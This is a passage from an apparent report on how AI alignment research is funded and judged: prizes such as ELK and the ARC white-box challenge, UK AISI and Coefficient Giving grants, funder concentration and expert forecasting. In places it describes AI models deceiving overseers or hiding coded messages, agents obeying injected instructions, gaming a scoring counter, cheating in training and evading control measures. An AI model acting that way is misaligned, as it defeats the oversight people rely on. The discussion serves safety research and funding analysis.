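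Even with these advantages, DARPA had to correct its test. It first announced that it had planted 70 flaws in the final, then revised the count to 63, which raised the teams' success rate from 77% to 86%. Tests in alignment research are likely to contain bigger mistakes, since a flaw in a program is much easier to define than a flaw in an AI system's goals.

### Paying for ideas about alignment

The first alignment prizes mostly paid for ideas, and judges decided which were good. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds from 2017 to 2019 and made 17 awards. According to the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, the rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The last round paid the most, $20,000, but drew the fewest entries. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* attributes this to a lack of prestige and the time the organisers had to spend. This fits the evidence from agricultural prizes,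 where the reputation of a medal mattered more than the size of the cash prize.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report honestly what it knows. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. If a thief fools the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while a person watching the video thinks it is safe. A model trained to answer questions about the diamond might learn to report the truth, or it might learn to report what a person would believe. Both approaches give the same answers in every case that people can check, so ordinary training can't distinguish between them.

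Because nobody could set a simple test for a solution, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. A proposal could win even if ARC then came up with a new counterexample that defeated it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. One group of winners proposed rewarding a model if its answers helped a second AI with some other task, since true answers should be more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. ARC countered that the model could hide a coded message in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC's *ELK prize results* credits some entries with new perspectives and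 tricks, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. ARC also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

The ELK contest was a poor way to buy a solution, but it may have been a better way to find people. *Consider trying the ELK contest* told potential entrants that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC to hire. One of the winners, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC and helped organise its 2026 challenge. A few thousand dollars is not much to pay for a serious attempt at ARC's own research problem, and such an attempt reveals more about a candidate than an interview does.

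Some funders have offered prizes for changing their minds. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid $50,000 for each first-prize essay in a 2023 contest on the risks from AI. One winner argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, according to the foundation's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The funder can judge whether an essay has persuaded it, but a persuasive essay may still be wrong.

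### Paying for tests of AI models

Two contests offered prizes for tests that AI models might fail. In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and collaborators launched the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks might reveal dangers that grow with a model's abilities. The organisers offered up to $250,000 but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, because no entry met the standard for a larger prize.

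Anyone could check the winning tasks by running them on models of different sizes. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon ran them on larger models. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed the pattern, and on six others the largest models had started to improve again. The prize had paid for results that were true of the models of 2022 but did not establish a law about how AI systems behave as they grow. Still, it cost little, and publishing the tasks let other researchers find the exceptions quickly.

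The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran SafeBench, a $250,000 contest for new safety benchmarks, in 2024 and 2025. It gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The top winners included Cybench, which measures how well AI models can hack, and AgentDojo, which measures whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. AI developers and government institutes have used these two benchmarks to evaluate models, so SafeBench's winners have been used more in practice than ELK's. However, both teams had published their benchmarks in papers in 2024 and might well have built them without a prize. The contest may have helped mainly by drawing attention to them.

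### The white-box challenge of 2026

The latest contest from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a numerical target. ARC wants to be able to find out whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many examples may not reveal this, because a highly capable system might recognise a test. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes ARC's hope that researchers can instead calculate a system's behaviour from the numbers inside it.

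The contest sets a far simpler version of the problem. Entrants write a program that receives a small, untrained neural network with random internal numbers. Using a fixed amount of computation, the program estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. The score depends on the average squared difference between these estimates and reference answers, which the organisers got by running the network a very large number of times. The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes and the second $100,000.

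In the first phase, which ended in July 2026, the best programs mostly relied on sampling. They ran the network on chosen inputs and averaged the results, the approach ARC hopes to replace. The organisers responded by making the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give other methods a better chance. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) also announced that programs could no longer do any computation outside the official counter, which ARC had warned was "definitely hackable". The organisers planned to run each team's final entry on networks that nobody had seen, to discourage programs that only fit the public test.

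A participant's review, *A technique census of Phase 1*, shows how much effort entrants put into studying the scoring system. They measured how much the counter added for different operations, and two teams worked out how the organisers had produced the reference answers. The programs at the top of the public ranking had errors roughly 100 times smaller than those of the best published method, but their creators had published nothing. The programs' errors were also getting close to the random error in the reference answers, so it was unclear whether the creators had found a better method or partly matched the organisers' mistakes.

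The census also cites one entrant's count of 1,405 graded submissions, of which 864 had beaten that entrant's own, nearly all without any explanation. It concludes that "score prizes reward silence" because a team that explains its method helps its rivals. This is a serious problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to understand neural networks and has no use for the winning program. ARC therefore set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves its understanding. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave these awards to ARC's discretion, so the part of the contest that matters most to safety again depends on expert judgement.

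Other contests require publication. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed on 30 November 2026, asked for programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The top ten teams have to publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Every submitting team shares authorship of a paper, and the best also get to present their work. Academics may value these rewards as much as plough makers valued medals. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) collects technical reports after its deadline and reviews them along with the results.

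### When a passing score is enough

Prizes work best for safety problems whose answers other people can check without trusting the winner. These answers include machine-checked proofs, counterexamples to mathematical conjectures, and security flaws, which an attacker can demonstrate.

ARC received an answer of the last kind on 4 December 2026, without offering a prize. It had conjectured that, for any computation with a random input, some method that uses the computation's structure can beat sampling by a certain margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding a counterexample. They also found several kinds of problem for which the speedup does exist. These results are useful to ARC because they show which methods are worth looking for. But they settle a question in mathematics,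 and much more research would be needed to get from there to knowing whether a particular AI system is safe.

The result also affects the economics of prizes. If an AI model can attempt a well-defined problem cheaply, a smaller prize will attract plenty of competitors. The sponsor might not need competitors at all, since it can run a model itself or work with a company that has a better one. Prizes would then be most useful where entrants have something the sponsor can't easily get, such as specialist knowledge, unusual data or a private model. More entries would also mean more work for human judges. ARC had trouble judging 197 ELK proposals consistently, and AI models could now produce thousands.

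For many safety problems, a good score is only indirect evidence. Suppose 100 teams enter methods for detecting hidden goals in AI models, and five of the methods would work on real systems. The test passes 90% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't. On average, 23.5 methods pass and 4.5 of those work, which is fewer than one in five. If a better test passed only 1% of the bad methods, more than four in five of those that passed would work. However, entrants will search for whatever the test rewards, so a larger prize will probably increase the share of bad methods that pass.

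The sponsor can improve its chances by checking winners in ways that the contest did not. Researchers at Anthropic let AI agents search for training methods that improve a model's results on safety benchmarks. They then tried the best method on a model 4.5 times as large, and also ran a separate audit in which another AI holds long conversations with the model to provoke bad behaviour. The method still helped in both cases, which is better evidence than the original score. A sponsor could hold back half the prize money until the winning method passes a similar second test, though small teams would wait longer to be paid.

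A safer use of prizes is to pay people to find failures in AI safeguards. Someone who gets an AI system to reveal dangerous information, or to sabotage a monitored task, has shown that the safeguard doesn't work, and the sponsor can repeat the attack to confirm the result. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguard may be sound, or the people who could break it may have found the prize too small.

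## How alignment funders choose among research directions now

Most alignment research funding comes as grants, not prizes, so funders have to choose what to support before they see results. Two large calls for proposals in 2025 began with a published list of research areas. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wanted to bring people into areas it thought the field neglected. Open Philanthropy, a US foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, mostly listed areas its own staff knew well.

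### Two lists of research areas

UK AISI launched its Alignment Project funding call in July 2025 with £15 million. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 areas: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training and elicitation, and AI control. The organisers deliberately chose areas they thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

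UK AISI's alignment team argued that this neglect arises because researchers find it hard to tell which problems are most critical, so they choose those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. The team proposed to take a plan for making AI safe, sketch the whole argument that it would work, and break the argument into smaller problems for different specialists. One such plan is to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. Resolution, a non-profit that members of the team later founded, points out that debate is useless if a safe outcome exists in theory but practical training can't reach it. Game theorists and people who study how neural networks learn could work on that problem.

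A gap in an argument is a better reason for naming an area than a shortage of proposals, because it shows why the work would matter. But the list also reflected the institute's own interests. The Alignment Project acknowledged that some areas had more detail because its teams or collaborators had worked on them, and many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate. Two of the seven expert advisers UK AISI named to guide the project, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised its search for provable guarantees, and advisers who share the organisers' theory are less likely to challenge it.

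AISI arranged the areas by academic discipline, so that a complexity theorist or an economist could go straight to questions written in familiar terms. This was a sensible way to reduce the cost of moving scientists to a new subject, which Myers found to be high in medicine. It also left researchers free to propose their own solutions, unlike the Air Force's narrow topics.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas. The foundation starred eight favourites, including tests of AI control, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training, and practical uses of interpretability. It held proposals in three others to a higher standard: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

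Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and that these weren't necessarily the most important ones. The bias is defensible because an evaluator who understands a subject can probably tell good proposals from bad ones more accurately, which raises r in the formula for the gain from selection. But an area that no evaluator understands can stay unfunded however promising it is.

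The foundation also had a different view of what the field lacked. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that by early 2025 better AI models had made experimental safety work easier. His staff concluded that money and people had replaced useful research paradigms as the main shortage. AISI put much more weight on theory. Both could be right, since one funder can expand work that is ready for more money while the other looks for alternatives in case that work fails.

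### Choosing projects and people

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners had raised the budget to £27 million, so the average grant was about £450,000.

The first application stage eliminated about seven in eight proposals. Researchers had up to 500 words to describe their problem and another 500 to describe what they would deliver. Officials assessed these applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled the results one week after the deadline, which is very little time to compare more than 800 proposals from a dozen disciplines.

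Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert whom the institute assigned. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions. Under the guidance, sponsors could not sit on the panel that judged their own applicants. This arrangement combines a programme manager's help with the independence of peer review. It probably improved the funded projects, but it also gave the institute's staff a chance to steer proposals towards their own ideas before anyone independent saw them.

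The 60 projects are varied. Economists at Yale and MIT will study rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should be allowed to remember. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the project's seven advisers. The published selection process doesn't give advisers a vote on grants, but the overlap illustrates how hard it is to find experts in a small field who don't want funding.

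Open Philanthropy asked applicants for only 300 words at first and promised a reply within two weeks. Its own staff then questioned the promising applicants and chose the grants. It expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million. It offered about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

The foundation gave $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025 across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before. Berger says the call helped cause the increase. The total covers all technical grants that year, not just those made through the call. The call had promised to give priority to its 21 listed areas while funding some work outside them, but the published totals don't show how much went to starred areas, other listed areas or topics outside the list.

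The largest grants since then came from direct conversations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports grants of $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The foundation approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

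ARPA-E's directors could also overrule reviewers, but they had outside reviews of each proposal, and their colleagues had criticised each programme before it opened. Coefficient Giving's process is faster and, for a typical grant, has fewer checks. Speed may matter more in AI safety than in energy, because a safety method is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

The Resolution grant also shows that the 2025 list only loosely constrains the foundation's choices. Some of Resolution's planned work matches a starred area, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals. But its overall aim, justified confidence that superintelligence is aligned, is closer to the moonshots for which Open Philanthropy had set a higher bar. The grant may have cleared that bar, or the foundation may have changed its mind about the area.

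With Resolution, Coefficient Giving chose people more than a research area. Resolution plans to appoint a handful of research directors with substantial freedom over their direction, team culture and hiring, and its final research areas will depend on who joins. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute takes a similar approach, as does Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) with its call for founders of new safety organisations.

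### Deciding whether to continue

The Alignment Project pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, so it can withhold money from a project that stalls. It will also review each final report to check whether the researchers delivered what they had agreed to. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended projects of only six to 24 months in general, and four to six months for those the institute funded directly. Stopping a six-month project early saves little money, so the decision whether to give a successful team a second grant is more important.

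The programme may not continue long enough to make that decision. AISI had planned to reopen applications in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Part of the reason may be that several people who ran the Alignment Project, including Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, have left for Resolution. ARPA-E's projects did well despite changes of director, but the agency had other directors to take over and a permanent budget.

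Coefficient Giving made part of its largest grant conditional. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. These conditions measure how fast Resolution grows rather than whether its research works, so a team pursuing a mistaken theory could still hire well.

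### Other ways to divide the choice

The AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Its calls for proposals cover much narrower subjects, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 grants, totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. One grantee is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and another is comparing how well people carry out cyber operations with and without AI.

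Manifund, an online funding platform, gives individual "regrantors" money to award without anyone else's approval. All its grants are public, and recipients can have the money within days. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, estimates that Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million in total, an average of about $26,000 each.

Regrantors with individual budgets can fund unusual ideas without a panel's agreement. They may not be able to spot promising projects that others miss, since the lone enthusiasts in Wang's study could not. Regrantors may do better than those reviewers because they spend a limited budget in public and can look for people who would never have applied. A better-supported argument for regranting is that a quick $26,000 grant can test an idea that isn't ready for a £450,000 one.

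The table gives the main designs. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) is the source for the Manifund and Schmidt Sciences averages.

| Funder or call | Who sets the area | Who selects | Grant size | Success rate | Power to stop | Published comparison of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | AISI, but applicants may propose others | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | £50,000 to £1m | At most 7.5% | Can withhold monthly payments | None known |
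| Open Philanthropy call, 2025 | Staff and technical advisers, but applicants may propose others | Staff | Usually $50,000 to $5m | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Coefficient Giving, direct grants in 2026 | Staff and grantees | Lead grantmaker and usually one other person | Up to $160m | Unclear | Varies; a third of the largest grant is conditional | None known |
| AI Safety Fund | The fund, through narrow calls | Proposal review run by the fund | About $0.5m on average | At most 11% | Unclear | None known |
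| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | The foundation | Unclear | About $370,000 on average | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Manifund regrants | Each regrantor | Each regrantor | About $26,000 on average across the platform | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

Applicants to the Alignment Project had roughly the same chance of funding as applicants to another UK AISI scheme, on society's resilience to AI. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that this scheme awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 from over 300 applications. OpenAI described the Alignment Project proposals it helped to pay for as already vetted and high-quality, so the original £15 million would probably have left out work that reviewers thought worth funding. The 7% success rate alone doesn't prove this, since a call that welcomes newcomers will attract some weak proposals.

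### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving spends more on AI safety than all the other foundations together. Its own figures for technical safety, security and building up the field are $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. The bulletin uses a broader estimate for 2025 and gives these figures for the larger funders:

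| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. A common way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result:

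effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Ten funders of equal size would score 10. The bulletin's estimates give about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, so funding is about as diverse as if it came from two or three equal, independent funders. These scores may be slightly off because some money is counted twice, when one funder pays another, and because the 2026 figures are mostly guesses. The list also leaves out governments, but adding the Alignment Project would make little difference because its £27 million (about $36 million) is less than a quarter of the Resolution grant.

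This concentration makes the foundation's admission about familiar areas more important. If ten funders of similar size each favoured what their staff knew, they would fund some of the areas the others missed. When one funder pays for more than half of the work, researchers in an area its staff don't understand have few other funders to approach. Berger seems aware of the danger, as he warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

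Outside researchers compete with AI companies for people, which partly explains Coefficient Giving's size. The companies don't publish comparable figures for their own alignment spending, so nobody can calculate how it compares with outside funding, but pay gives some idea of the gap. Berger writes that people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at large AI companies. If such a researcher costs a company $3 million a year, the entire Alignment Project budget would pay for 12 of them for one year, without any computing. Resolution will pay well above academic and non-profit norms but doesn't expect to match the equity that AI developers offer.

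AI companies can spend more on safety research without pursuing more research directions. Resolution's founders argue that safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They have an interest in that view because they are raising money for an alternative, but OpenAI makes a related point in explaining why it funds outside research.

### When companies co-fund a public programme

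OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fifth of its total funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Corporate backers could steer public research towards questions that suit them, or away from results that would embarrass them.

OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its funding doesn't create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process", and only increases the number of vetted projects that the programme can afford. The timing supports this, since AISI already had a large pool of reviewed proposals when OpenAI joined. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money paid for about 12 of the 60 projects. If AISI used it to fund the next proposals in its ranking, OpenAI had no say in which projects those were.

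That assurance covers only OpenAI. AISI's guidance let every funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined before the call opened. It is unclear whether either company scored applications this way. AISI could remove most of the doubt by barring companies from scoring, or by publishing who scored each application and who funded each project.

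Companies could also influence a programme without changing the scores. The partners who joined after the launch supplied £12 million of the £27 million, so a government that wanted another round of the same size would have reason to keep them happy. Applicants who know this might avoid proposing projects such as an audit of a sponsor's models. There is no evidence that this has happened.

OpenAI explains its giving by arguing that companies are best placed to do research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing, while independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit a company's plans. This is a fair description of who has which resources, and it supports funding diverse approaches. But if funders accepted it as a rule, few independent researchers would study the most capable models, which most need outside scrutiny. Giving outsiders access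 to these models would help, but company money alone doesn't provide it.

The AI Safety Fund gives companies a more direct role. The non-profit Meridian Institute managed it, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by the same four AI companies that helped pay for the fund, then took over. The Forum now chooses the subjects and manages the grants, and it plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. This arrangement may be acceptable for testing biological risks, where companies and the public want much the same answer, but less so for research on whether the companies' own safeguards work.

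Some funders that take no money from AI companies also depend on them. Coefficient Giving funds much of the work of Redwood Research, which helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to become one of the largest safety funders, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

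Anthropic has since gone public, but its share price could fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low". Another suggested that safety money might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would be slower. But a laboratory that was relying on that money for two years of salaries would still lose its staff.

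### Listed areas against open proposals

No funder appears to have compared the results of work in its listed areas with the results of work from outside them. The Alignment Project is well placed to try, because it has hundreds of scored applications, including 41 that reached the final stage but were not funded, and it will receive a final report from every grantee. But its application form asked all applicants to choose the priority area that their proposal mostly fitted, so the institute would have to go back and mark the proposals that didn't really belong to any.

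Sixty projects are also too few for a sensitive comparison. Even if half came from outside the list, AISI could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations between the two groups. Adding 200 projects from Coefficient Giving, again split evenly, would reduce that minimum to about 0.35. The two funders would first have to agree on a measure of success, such as whether an AI developer adopted the method within three years.

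Coefficient Giving would face a further problem because it used different bars for different areas. Suppose proposals in starred areas and in higher-bar areas are equally good, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the foundation funds starred proposals worth at least 6 and others worth at least 8, the starred grants will average 8 and the others 9, so the less favoured areas will look better even though they aren't. A fair test would compare the grants that only just cleared each bar, so the foundation would need to record how close each decision was when making it.

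## How well experts and AI models predict which alignment research will succeed

When Open Philanthropy starred eight of its 21 research areas, it was predicting that work in them would be more useful than work in the others. Nobody has checked such predictions for alignment research the way Japan has checked the forecasts in its Delphi surveys. Indirect evidence comes from expert surveys, the later history of some research directions, and tests in which people or AI models predict how research will turn out.

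### A survey of research priorities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the most detailed survey. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate them. The researchers were mainly people who had written important papers in those areas. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profits.

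Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The "importance" statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. The "tractability" statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement. The table shows some of the areas closest to alignment.

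| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Model organisms | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
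| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (interpretability) | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

Practical testing and monitoring scored well in the survey, while theory scored badly. This is partly because the survey asked about measurable progress within two years, and a theory that needs ten years of work can't score well on that. The survey therefore doesn't settle whether UK AISI was right to put more weight on theory than Open Philanthropy did. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* found a similar conflict in AI security, where many of the most important priorities were also among the hardest to carry out.

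The exact ranks mean little with so few raters. Tests of AI models' hacking abilities ranked fifth, based on scores from four raters. If one of them had scored the area's importance two points lower, it would have ranked about 15th.

The experts disagreed sharply about some areas. Ratings picked at random would have had a variance of about 2. Ratings of the importance of feature and circuit analysis had a variance of 2.95. For "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", the variance was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Some respondents must have given very high ratings and others very low ones, and an average near the middle of the scale hides this.

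### Why agreement is not accuracy

Funders and governments are often told that experts agree. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* cites "substantial expert consensus" on research priorities in its case for federal action.

In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the five areas respondents agreed on most all ranked in the top 15. This is partly because an average close to the maximum of 5 leaves little room for disagreement. Respondents also chose which fields to rate, and people who work on a problem tend to think it matters. More importantly, nobody has yet tracked which of the 105 areas produced something useful.

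If experts often disagree about which of two proposals is better, some of them must often be wrong, so low agreement limits how accurate they can be. High agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because experts can share a mistake. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement among AI safety researchers in *TASTE*. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety experiments, then had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience score them, with four researchers scoring each proposal. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

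A formula connects this figure with predictive validity. If scores and values are normally distributed, a judge whose scores have a correlation of r with the true value picks the better of two random projects with probability

chance of picking the better project = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A judge whose scores correlate with outcomes at r = 0.2, about the level estimated for NIH reviewers, is right 56% of the time. The same formula relates the correlation between two judges' scores to the chance that they agree, so 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.09. If both judges are equally good and make independent errors, each judge's correlation with outcomes is the square root of that, or about 0.3. Sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from zero to 0.5.

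Even a predictive validity of 0.3 for a single judge may be optimistic. If judges' errors were independent, averaging the scores of four such judges would raise predictive validity above 0.5. NIH panels average more than four scores and still seem to reach only about 0.2. Either reviewers share many of their errors, or much of a project's success depends on luck.

After scoring alone, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher with the two who had not joined that discussion, so any increase in agreement could not come from one partner persuading the other. Overall, agreement did not increase. It rose to 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, a figure based on 65 comparisons. A funder could still try giving more weight to reviewers who remain confident after hearing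 the objections.

The researchers agreed more about large differences. When one confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart, others preferred the same one 77% of the time. Real applications may also be easier to rank than these proposals, which all came from one AI model. But nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so this agreement doesn't show that the researchers were right.

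### Three research directions over time

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of a favoured alignment method that disappointed its supporters. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

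x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of numbers, b is a constant, each d is a dictionary entry, and each f measures how strongly that entry is present. In the original version, training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the total size of the f's. The penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers hoped that each entry would then stand for something a person could recognise, such as a request for help with a crime.

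In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that recent work had found sparse autoencoders effective at discovering interpretable features. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) then released a large free collection of trained autoencoders, because few researchers outside industry could afford to train their own.

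The team next tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Linear probes, which learn a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers from labelled examples, did better and took little compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in 2025 that the team was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

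Other studies reached similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple baselines could do about as well. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, called the results "substantially more negative" than those of a few months earlier. It also warned that how well an autoencoder reconstructs the original numbers, a common measure of progress, may be a poor guide to its usefulness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test with known features, of which the autoencoders recovered only 9%.

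These results aren't all independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both DeepMind's study and Kantamneni's. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the method may be useful for other tasks. The original bet may still have been reasonable, because the team tested a plausible idea and changed course about a year later. A public funder that had awarded a five-year grant for the same work in 2024 would have found it much harder to change course.

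In hindsight, the survey's respondents seem to have judged interpretability fairly well. They strongly agreed that validating and applying its methods was valuable, but were divided over feature and circuit analysis, which probably includes sparse autoencoders. However, the survey ran until March 2025, so some respondents may already have seen disappointing results when they answered.

AI control did better, at least in attracting researchers. The non-profit Redwood Research developed the approach with money from several foundations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists people working on it at Redwood, UK AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that an approach foundations fund early can spread to companies and governments. It doesn't show that control would stop a dangerous model, because the main test would be an AI system that seriously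 tries to defeat the controls.

Inoculation prompting seems to have surprised more people. Developers tell a model during training to misbehave in a mild way, for example by saying that cheating is allowed in a particular programming exercise. The model may then learn to cheat when told to, instead of learning to cheat in general. When the instruction is removed after training, the model behaves better.

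None of the 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey was named after this idea, but later in 2025 Arb Research gave it a separate entry and described it as funded by most of the industry. This is only weak evidence that experts failed to foresee it, since a broad area such as the effects of fine-tuning could have included it. But a funding call limited to named methods would probably have excluded it, and telling a model to misbehave sounds like a mistake without an explanation of why it might help.

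### Why memorable cases mislead

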